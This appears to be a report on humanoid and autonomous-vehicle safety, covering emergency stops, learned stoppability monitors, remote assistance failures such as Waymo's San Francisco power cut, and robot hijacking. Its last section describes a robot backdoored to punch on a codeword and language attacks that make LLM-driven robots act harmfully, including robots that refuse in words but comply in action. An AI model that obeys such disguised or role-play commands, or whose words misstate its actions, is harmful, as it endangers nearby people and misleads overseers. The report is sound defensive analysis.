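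Cutting power can also let a load fall. After a category 0 stop, a motor coasts to rest unless an outside force keeps it moving, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*. Gravity can keep a raised arm moving, so the arm needs brakes that close automatically when it loses power. Universal Robots' *UR20 User Manual* (2024) also lists objects falling from the gripper after a power interruption as a hazard. A gripper that springs shut would prevent this, but it would also keep a trapped finger pinned.

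The mammography robot described earlier shows why none of the categories is enough by itself. The patient may fall if the arms supporting her go limp, but arms that freeze may keep pressing on her while she is in pain. A better stop would support the patient's weight, limit the pressure and let a nurse move the arms by hand. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, includes requirements for moving an industrial robot without drive power, which would also help free someone trapped against a rack.

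The UR20 manual gives stopping times and distances for several loads, up to 25 kg. A user can set a maximum stopping distance, and the arm then slows down when needed so that it can stop within that distance. This would be useful in a walking robot, but whether such a robot can stop depends on much more than its speed and load.

### Why cutting power makes a two-legged robot fall

A walking robot tips forward in each step and catches itself with the next foot. Engineers can estimate where that foot has to land using the capture point, one of the stability measures that Prather and Keller discuss. In a simple model that puts the robot's whole mass at height h, the capture point is

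x_c = x + v√(h/g)

where x is the position of the centre of mass, v is its speed and g is 9.8 m/s². If the centre of mass of a warehouse robot is 0.9 m high, the square root is 0.30 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot has to put a foot about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If the motors lose power in mid-step, the foot probably won't get there.

Joint brakes don't always keep a humanoid from falling, because with its joints locked it stays up only if its weight is over its feet and it is barely moving. An unpowered arm with its brakes on is conventionally considered safe, but Prather and Keller advise assuming that a humanoid locked in the same way is unstable.

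A fall during a protective stop is also especially likely to hurt someone, because most of these stops are triggered by a person coming close. Suppose each robot in the example warehouse makes ten protective stops a day and 1% of them end in a fall. The fleet would have ten such falls a day, compared with the 1.6 assumed so far, and most would happen near a worker. Adding protective stops could then increase injuries.

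### Stepping, kneeling, slumping or falling

A robot that still has power and enough control can take another step or two and then stand still. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* describes humanoids that run a few steps, regain their balance and return to standing. Stopping this way avoids a fall, but the robot keeps moving after the stop command and needs free floor to step on. Prather and Keller warn that balancing movements, such as recoiling, can create new hazards. The robot also has to keep balancing while standing, so a safety controller that checks for standstill has to allow some swaying.

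Kneeling or sitting takes longer but can end in a posture that needs no power, which makes it better for a long wait. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass by 0.4 m, a later topple releases about 235 joules instead of 470. However, a descending knee or box could trap someone's foot.

A robot can also damp its joints. The motors resist movement, like a door closer, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. Damping doesn't need the balance software, so it can still work after that software fails, but it doesn't control where the robot lands.

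The last option is for the robot to fall in a chosen direction. Prather and Keller suggest that a humanoid near a person should stand so that it would fall away from that person if it lost power. In a warehouse aisle with workers on both sides, there may be no safe direction.

### One manufacturer's stop procedure

Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for its four-legged RBQ robot, describes two ways to stop the robot by hand. A button on the robot's back puts every joint into high damping. The robot then ignores movement commands and may settle to the floor. A button in the control app cuts power to all the motors, and the company advises using it only in critical situations.

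According to the manual, users should assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. If a warehouse robot walking at 1 m/s needed a full metre to stop and slowed steadily, it would take two seconds. With the other numbers used earlier, the separation distance would rise from 1.6 m to about 4.8 m, mostly because a worker could walk 3.2 m in those two seconds.

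The robot may still move after the power is off. Its legs don't lock, so it can slide or roll on slopes, stairs or slippery floors. Users are told to check the floor and the robot's posture before they approach.

To recover from an emergency stop, the user turns the button to release it, makes the robot stand, and then finds and fixes the cause before putting the robot back to work. For the warehouse robots, it would be safer to look for the cause first, because standing up could be especially dangerous if a knee motor is faulty.

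The button's position is also a problem because someone has to come within arm's length of a misbehaving robot to press it. The app works from further away but has a different effect. The UR20 manual lists confusion over what several emergency stop buttons control as a hazard, and someone under stress could easily confuse the button's effect with the app's.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

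Whether a stop works depends on what the robot is doing when it begins. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define this as a reach-avoid problem. The robot has to reach a stable resting posture within a time limit and avoid falls, forbidden collisions and overextended joints on the way. For a stop that begins in state x, the probability of success is

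V(x) = Pr(x_T ∈ R for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ S for all t ≤ T | x_0 = x)

R is the set of resting postures, S is the set of safe states and T_max is the time limit. A state x includes the position and speed of every joint, and it is "stoppable" if V(x) is at least some chosen level. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the stop program, because a robot that can't stand still in time might still manage to kneel.

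The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, estimated V by simulation. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid doing one task, which was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it and put it down. They then placed a simulated robot in one of the recorded states, started the stop program and labelled the result 1 for success or 0 for failure. They repeated this for thousands of states and trained a small network to predict the label. The same state can lead to success in one trial and failure in another, so the prediction that minimises the training penalty is the probability of success.

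Most states are easy to classify, so the researchers concentrated on the difficult ones. After each round of training, they found where the network made its largest errors, collected more examples there and trained it again. After 17 rounds and 7,339 examples, it recognised 87.9% of unstoppable states, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples.

According to the labels, about 28% of the stops simulated at evenly spaced moments in the task failed. Many of these failures happened while the robot was standing still, because the stop program moved its arms to a fixed position without checking for obstacles and they hit something. Stopping was mostly safe while the robot was walking, but risky while it was picking up or putting down the object. A program that first moved the arms clear of the conveyor might prevent many of these failures without prediction.

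The monitor can be more or less cautious. The table shows three of the settings tested in simulation.

| Setting | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the monitor could trigger a stop automatically before the robot enters an unstoppable state. At the cautious setting, it would also interrupt the robot in 38% of the states from which it could have stopped safely. In a test on five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones. The correct answers for these runs also came from simulated stops, so the test does not show how often a real stop would succeed.

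When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the share of unstoppable states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot no longer slid slightly during a sudden stop, so its momentum tipped it over the edges of its feet. Cleaning or recoating a warehouse floor could therefore make the monitor less reliable.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unstoppable states meets safety integrity level 2, roughly equivalent to performance level d. Their claim seems too generous. If a robot entered an unstoppable state once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6% of them would miss one about every 160 hours, whereas performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

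*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), published in September, describes a system called Safe-Stop that also decides what to do when a stop is likely to fail. It has a learned stop policy and two estimators. One learns from the results of actual stop attempts by that policy. The other uses a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, which works backwards from the resting states. In its standard form, the calculation gives each state a value

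V(x) = min{s(x), max{r(x), V(x′)}}

where s(x) is positive if the state is safe, r(x) is positive if the robot is at rest, and x′ is the next state. A state has a positive value only if it is safe and is either already a resting state or leads to another state with a positive value. Unlike the first estimator's probability, this value measures how much margin the robot has.

Safe-Stop attempts the stop only if both estimators predict success. Otherwise it damps the joints and lets the robot go down. Requiring agreement makes one estimator's mistake less likely to start a stop that will fail, but the robot will also go down more often when it could have stayed upright. If each estimator wrongly rejected 10% of stoppable states, the robot might go down in up to 20% of them, possibly beside a worker.

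Safe-Stop's stop policy and estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing beforehand, so they don't need retraining for each task. A manufacturer that updates its box-carrying policy every month could keep the same stop system, but would still have to check that each new policy doesn't put the robot in states from which it can't stop.

### Protecting the robot in a fall

When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still affect how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise such falls from the robot's joint readings, tilt and rotation. They generated 81,920 simulated runs by making a humanoid slip or trip, pushing it, or delaying its commands. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. Leaving out the ambiguous period in between improved the predictions.

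With one setting, the network warned of falls an average of 0.41 seconds ahead and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. Because the network checks the robot 50 times a second, that rate would produce about 108 wrong classifications an hour. Ordinary walking should produce fewer, because the test runs included severe disturbances. The network also gave no false alarms when the researchers pushed a real robot. The warehouse would still need to measure the rate over many hours, because a false alarm could make a healthy robot drop to the floor.

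After an alarm, a second learned policy takes over. Its training penalized large impacts, counting those to the head and hands 1,000 times as much as those to the shins. The policy learned to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the ground. In over 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons, compared with 3,138 for damping and 4,036 when the walking policy kept running. On a real Unitree G1, the peak impulse, a measure of force over time, was 22% lower than with damping.

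Meng and colleagues designed SafeFall to protect the robot, not bystanders. The policy isn't penalized for hitting a person, and it has no camera images, so it can't detect where people are. An arm that swings out to protect the robot's head could hit a child. The 0.41-second warning wouldn't help a bystander much either, because even someone who reacted instantly and walked at 1.6 m/s would move only 66 cm. The system also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

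Padding can protect both the robot and its surroundings without any prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a soft material that stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, a 12 mm layer reduced the peak force by 87%. The padding also prevented visible damage to a concrete floor when they repeatedly dropped an elbow joint onto it. Neither test measured injury to a person, and padding doesn't make a robot lighter, so the robot could still trap someone.

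### Learned stops or fixed ones

The argument for a learned stop is that the right response changes from moment to moment. A fixed program that is safe when the robot stands in an open aisle may drive its arm into a conveyor when it stands beside one. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that robots should slow down, reroute or pause depending on the situation instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop.

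The case for a fixed stop is that inspectors can understand it and test it repeatedly. A learned stop may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions that made the robot's main policy fail, especially if both use the same sensors or computer. It might also delay the stop. Stopping half a second later could be safer if an arm is over a conveyor, but Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows how dangerous waiting can be.

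A fixed program can still be hard to certify. Prather and Keller point out that the success of any balancing function, learned or not, depends on the robot's posture and surroundings. Engineers can't easily express its reliability as failures per hour, and no standard tests for it exist yet. The draft ISO 25785-1 may eventually help.

For now, the best approach is probably to restrict the robot so that a simple stop works almost everywhere. The warehouse could limit speed near people, ban long reaches in shared aisles and keep workers far enough away that a robot could not fall on them. The manufacturer could use a learned monitor during development to find postures from which the stop fails, then change the task or the stop program. If the monitor also runs during work, it should only be able to make the robot more cautious, as with other runtime monitors.

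### What a car does instead

A driverless car can create a new danger by stopping in a bad place. Car engineers call its safe state a minimum risk condition, and Sun and colleagues give the example of pulling over to the roadside. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires it to keep steering and sensing correctly. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

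Either kind of stop can also block an ambulance and delay help for a patient several streets away, even if everyone in and around the car is safe. The car therefore needs some way to move again, or someone needs to be able to move it.

The same thing could happen in the example warehouse if a robot knelt in front of a fire exit. The managers can mark places where robots should not stop if they can still walk a little further. Staff also need a safe way to drag or lift a 60 kg robot out of the way if it can't walk.

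### Testing the stop

ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring the stopping time and distance of industrial robots. Testers of walking robots also need to vary when the stop begins. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends randomly timing the withdrawal of a robot's permission to act and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. The tests should include turns, heavy boxes and half-finished grasps, with mannequins in place of workers.

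If 300 random stops produced no falls, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of stops end in a fall. At ten protective stops per robot per day, the fleet could still have nearly ten falls a day. The managers should therefore count stops as well as falls during the staged release.

| What to check | A test for the example warehouse |
|---|---|
| Who can trigger the stop? | Ask a cleaner, a temporary worker and a visiting driver to stop a robot without help |
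| From how far? | Try every button and remote control from the far end of each aisle and behind full racks |
| With what delay? | Film the button and the robot together, and measure the time until the robot begins to slow and until it is at rest |
| What happens after loss of communication? | Switch off the network while robots are walking, turning and lifting |
| What prevents a restart? | Release the button, reconnect the network and restore the power, each time checking that the robot stays still |

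Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 26 cm to the separation distance, because in that time the robot walks 10 cm and a worker approaching it walks 16 cm.

A wireless stop button doesn't work if its command fails to arrive, so the robot should also receive a regular signal and stop when that signal is missing. If the robot waits half a second before reacting, it walks another 50 cm. With a much shorter wait, a brief network fault could stop all 100 robots at once, so the testers should check that the whole fleet can stop at the same time without robots falling or blocking an escape route.

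Restarting needs at least as much attention, because many workers have died when a robot started again. Universal Robots reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 explicitly requires a safety-rated interlock against unintended restarts, which the previous edition did not. Releasing an emergency stop button should allow a restart but not trigger one. Restarting should require a separate command from someone with a clear view, as with the reset button for a closed aisle.

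## Remote human help and its limits

A robot that has stopped safely may still block an aisle or a street, and its software may be unable to work out how to continue. Many operators therefore use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from the robot or guides it. This works well when one robot is stuck and can wait, but badly in an emergency that lasts less than a second or when hundreds of robots need help at once.

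### Four forms of help

Remote staff can watch a robot, answer its questions, suggest a path or drive it directly. The table shows roughly what each form demands.

| Form of help | Example in the warehouse | Tolerable delay | Data | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Looking for robots that are stuck | Seconds | Status signals or video from every robot | Constant, though little happens |
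| Answering a question | "Is this box damaged?" | Seconds or more, if the robot can wait safely | A few pictures | Brief |
| Suggesting a path | Drawing a route around a fallen pallet | Seconds, if the robot checks the route itself | Current pictures and a map | Full, for a minute or so |
| Driving directly | Steering a robot away from a fire exit | A few tenths of a second | Live video from several cameras | Full, with one person per robot |

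Driving a robot directly uses much more data than sending a picture. If a compressed picture is 2 megabits and a video stream needs 5 megabits per second, a robot with four cameras sends as much data in one second of direct driving as in ten pictures. Sixty such robots driven at once would need 1.2 gigabits per second, which could overload a warehouse's wireless network.

With the first three forms, the robot's own software still controls its movements. Aurora (2026) and six other operators of driverless vehicles said in letters to US senator Edward Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Only Tesla lets staff remotely drive its cars in service, which it describes as a last resort and limits to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

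Even a short wrong answer from a remote worker can cause harm. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car could reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation.

### Why help comes too late to prevent a collision

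If a worker steps out one metre ahead of a warehouse robot that is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.25 m to stop, the robot must start braking within 0.75 seconds. The typical delay between a Waymo car and the company's American staff is 0.15 seconds each way. Over a similar link, sending the picture and returning the stop command would take 0.3 seconds, leaving a remote supervisor 0.45 seconds to notice the worker, understand the danger and press a button. Drivers usually need more than a second to brake for something unexpected, so the supervisor would probably react too late.

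Waymo accepts this limit in its letter, writing that its requests for help "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", so the car has to avoid collisions by itself.

Delay also explains the low speed limits for direct driving. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues that suggests a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 m in that time.

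People also need time to understand a situation they have just joined. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control.

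Those drivers were sitting in the vehicle, but a remote worker sees the scene only through cameras, can't feel the vehicle move, and may have been helping a different robot moments earlier. Constant watching would give the worker more context, but people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens, as the employee in Uber's test car in Tempe showed. It is therefore safer for the robot to stop before asking for help.

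### How many people the warehouse needs

Suppose each of the 100 robots asks for help once an hour and each request takes three minutes. The average number of people busy is

100 × 3/60 = 5

Five people would not be enough, because requests sometimes arrive close together and the staff would never have spare time to clear the backlog. A standard queueing formula, which assumes requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of almost two minutes with six people and about ten seconds with eight. Checking every alarm from a runtime monitor, including the false ones, would require more staff.

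Now suppose something affects every robot, such as a power cut that leaves only emergency lighting, and each robot needs help every five minutes:

100 × 3/5 = 60

Eight people could help each robot only once every 37.5 minutes. Each robot would then work for two minutes before it needed help again. At any moment, about 87 of the 100 robots would be waiting in the aisles.

Employing 60 people for a rare bad hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. The managers could instead design the robots to need less help when a disturbance affects many of them at once, or withdraw them before the queue for help builds up. They need to decide this in advance, because a robot that can't leave the aisle without help will add to the queue.

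### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

The cars should have been able to cross the junctions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

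Waymo (2026) gives its fullest account in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. It says the first lights failed around noon and its cars had no notable trouble for hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Because one car could stop several times, some news reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Waymo notes that the total also includes ordinary traffic delays. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

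The cars were stopped for a combined total of at least 53 hours. Waymo didn't publish how much of that time they were blocking traffic. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request goes to whoever is free and covers only one car.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage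 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote help depends on those networks.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems right, since the cars could handle a junction with its traffic lights out and the company had about five hours between the first lights failing and the surge.

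Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there no longer need to request help at each junction, as a manager explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This replaces hundreds of answers with one instruction, but a mistake in it would affect every car in the region.

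At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. KQED reports that, from July 2026, a state law required operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. In May, the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and in August it approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The commission's staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

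### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives a figure of 80 to 100 and reports that the cars stopped because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud system. Several other vehicles hit them from behind, but police reported no injuries.

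Help for passengers also failed. The Republic, an American newspaper, describes a screen showing a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, according to Ifeng's report on the service's return.

In San Francisco, too few people were available to answer the cars' requests for help. If Ifeng's explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is correct, more staff would not have helped there, because the cars couldn't contact them. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by September, according to FintecDaily (金融科技日报). China has since drafted a mandatory standard that would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems.

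Dozens of Waymo's cars also got stuck in San Francisco traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused service again before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Pausing early costs some fares, but it is more reliable than rescuing cars one at a time.

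### What operators disclose about their staff

The companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office give the following details.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
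| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US sites, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 |

Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Even if all 70 had worked only on the San Francisco power cut, each would have had about 12 cars to look after.

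About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office objects to the distance and the licences. The distance adds a tenth of a second of delay, which hardly matters for a question that takes several seconds to answer but would matter if the staff drove the cars directly. Their knowledge of local traffic rules is a more serious concern. Waymo says it trains these workers on American road rules and leaves collisions and other complex events to a specialist team in the United States.

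Training and working hours vary by company. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Waymo certifies staff separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published error rates that would show which approach works better.

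### A stranger's view of the home

Remote help also raises a privacy problem in homes. In October 2025, the robot company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for housework, and said its staff could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Owners would have to approve each session, and could blur people in the video and mark rooms as off limits.

These measures help, but the person steering the robot still has to see the room. Motional can block its remote staff from the cameras inside its cars because they need to see only the road. A home robot works inside a private space, where its operator can see letters on the table and medicines by the bed. Visitors and children may appear on camera without having agreed to it, and someone who hijacked the connection would see everything the operator sees.

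Pictures can also spread further than the owner expects. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers labelling images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to the recording, but few of them can have expected the images to be shared online.

Direct driving is also expensive. If each robot needs two hours of it a day, one person working eight hours can serve only four homes. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to switch to brief questions and still pictures, which would also expose less of the home.

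### A safety net that can hide failures

Supporters of remote help argue that it makes early deployment safer, because a robot can stop and ask instead of guessing. The answers can also become training data. Motional says that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

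One objection to remote help is that it hides how often robots fail. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers, and that publishing the details would help competitors. The first point is reasonable, but Waymo could leave those requests out and publish how often a human answer changed what the car did.

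In the warehouse, one request for help per robot per hour adds up to 1,600 a day, and the robots carry 32,000 boxes in that time. If every request would otherwise have ended in a failed delivery, the robots fail 5% of the time without help, even if the official record shows no failures. The managers should record the failure rate both with and without help, because the robots will fail at the higher rate when the network goes down.

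Remote help makes early deployment safer only if the robots are safe while they wait for it. Aurora requires this of its trucks, which should pull off the road safely if nobody responds. The warehouse can test its robots in the first stage of release, while the aisles are closed to workers, by leaving some requests for help unanswered and checking where the robots stop and whether they stay upright.

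## Protecting robots from hijacking and malicious commands

The connection that lets a remote worker guide a stuck robot could also let an intruder steer it. The robot's motors, sensors and software may all work as designed while it follows the intruder's commands. Most of the studies Sárosi reviewed concentrate on physical safety, and fewer deal with cybersecurity.

### How a security fault becomes a physical one

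An intruder who controls a warehouse robot's main computer can steal or destroy data, as on an office computer, but can also move a 60 kg machine. At a hacker conference in December 2025, researchers altered a humanoid's software so that it punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword, according to heise online's *39C3*. An intruder could also disable a safety feature so that the robot causes harm during normal work. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who took control of a Unitree G1, warned that someone could disable its collision detection (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

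Attacks undermine the usual way of calculating risk. Keeping workers out of reach of each robot 99.9% of the time helps if robots fall at random, but an intruder can wait for the other 0.1%. The failure rates used for performance levels also exclude sabotage, which could disable the same safety function in all 100 robots in one afternoon. Nobody can use the robots' working hours to estimate how often such an attack will happen, so it is more useful to consider what each kind of access would let intruders do, and then to limit what they can do.

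### Where an attacker can get in

| Point to protect | What an attacker could do | Possible result in the example warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Radio links | Send commands from nearby, or block genuine ones | A robot enters an aisle where a worker is kneeling |
| Cloud accounts | Use the access of the warehouse or the manufacturer | The whole fleet gets dangerous routes |
| Software updates | Install an altered version | Robots walk faster near people and report a normal speed |
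| Sensors | Blind them or create misleading readings | A robot doesn't detect someone in its path |
| Language instructions | Persuade the robot to do something harmful | A robot stacks boxes in front of a fire exit |

On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Of 255 weaknesses specific to robots, 65.5% allowed an attack over a network without a login or any action by the user, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The group found confirmed fixes for only half of the robot weaknesses, compared with 90% of those in AI software. It judged that about a third of the robot weaknesses could seriously affect physical safety. The database records known weaknesses, not attacks, and its contents partly reflect which robots researchers can afford to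 buy and take apart.

The newest way to hijack a robot is through language, which may require no technical skill. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which words alone were enough to make a robot dog attack a person. Attackers may disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one or prompt the model to take on a different role. *BadRobot*, a study summarised in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), also exploited a gap between what a robot says and what it does. A robot's verbal refusal is therefore poor evidence that it won't carry out the command.

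### The Unitree disclosure of September 2025

Unitree's robots use Bluetooth to help owners connect them to Wi-Fi. In the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, every unit had the same built-in encryption key and didn't properly check what it received during this set-up. Anyone within Bluetooth range, reportedly about 30 metres, could take complete control of the robot.

Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov discovered the flaw. They first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas. On 20 July, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. The company stopped replying that month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers published their findings on 20 September, 129 days after their first message.

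They warned that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. If each infected robot in the example warehouse infected one more every minute, all 100 would be infected within seven minutes, possibly before a supervisor had reached the first one to see what was wrong.

After four months without a promised date for a fix, a public warning was reasonable, because owners can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. But publishing a flaw before it is fixed also informs attackers, and the warning didn't need to include everything they would want. Makris had already posted the shared keys online in July. The researchers had also tried to warn a British police force that was testing a Go2, but Makris says it ignored them.

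On 29 September, Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed this flaw. A year after the disclosure, it was still unclear whether Unitree had fixed it. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) cites a report that independent researchers had not documented any public firmware patch, and that the underlying design was still in use.

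In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to disable Bluetooth. The isolated network would limit what a hijacked robot could reach, but wouldn't prevent the hijacking. Disabling Bluetooth would prevent it, but many owners may be unable to do that. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Those owners could at least switch the robot off when they weren't using it and keep it away from places where strangers could come within Bluetooth range.

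Unitree responded better in 2026, when Laflamme found a different route into the G1. Part of the problem was that Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check within about two months of his report, paid him a reward and earned his praise. Fixing the robots' own software took longer. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify a fixed version on 28 August. Laflamme says Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it.

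### Vacuum cleaners that could command each other

Shark robot vacuum cleaners show how a fault in one home can affect many others. Each vacuum used a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, to connect to a cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum could authorise commands to others in the same cloud region. He bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to take control of the other. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

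Over 24 hours he observed more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them returned a reply associated with the command feature. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he didn't take control of those machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals did. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, corrected the permissions in its cloud service, and tokay0 recorded the flaw as fixed on 20 July 2026. Owners didn't have to install anything, a major advantage of a cloud-side fix because many people never update a vacuum cleaner.

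### Defences and how they fail

A separate network isolates the robots from office computers, guest Wi-Fi and the open internet. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, guidance from the Czech Technical University, recommends blocking all traffic by default, allowing only what the robots need and logging it. Blocking traffic by default also restricts what the robots send out. Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree G1 sent data to remote servers every 300 seconds, although Unitree denies collecting private data without permission. Disconnecting the robots completely is safer still, but it prevents remote assistance and automatic updates.

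Isolating a robot's network doesn't stop an attacker who is already on it. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes a four-legged robot that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi network could steer without logging in. An attacker could get onto an otherwise isolated network through a technician's infected laptop, and one who connects to a robot over Bluetooth doesn't need to be on the network.

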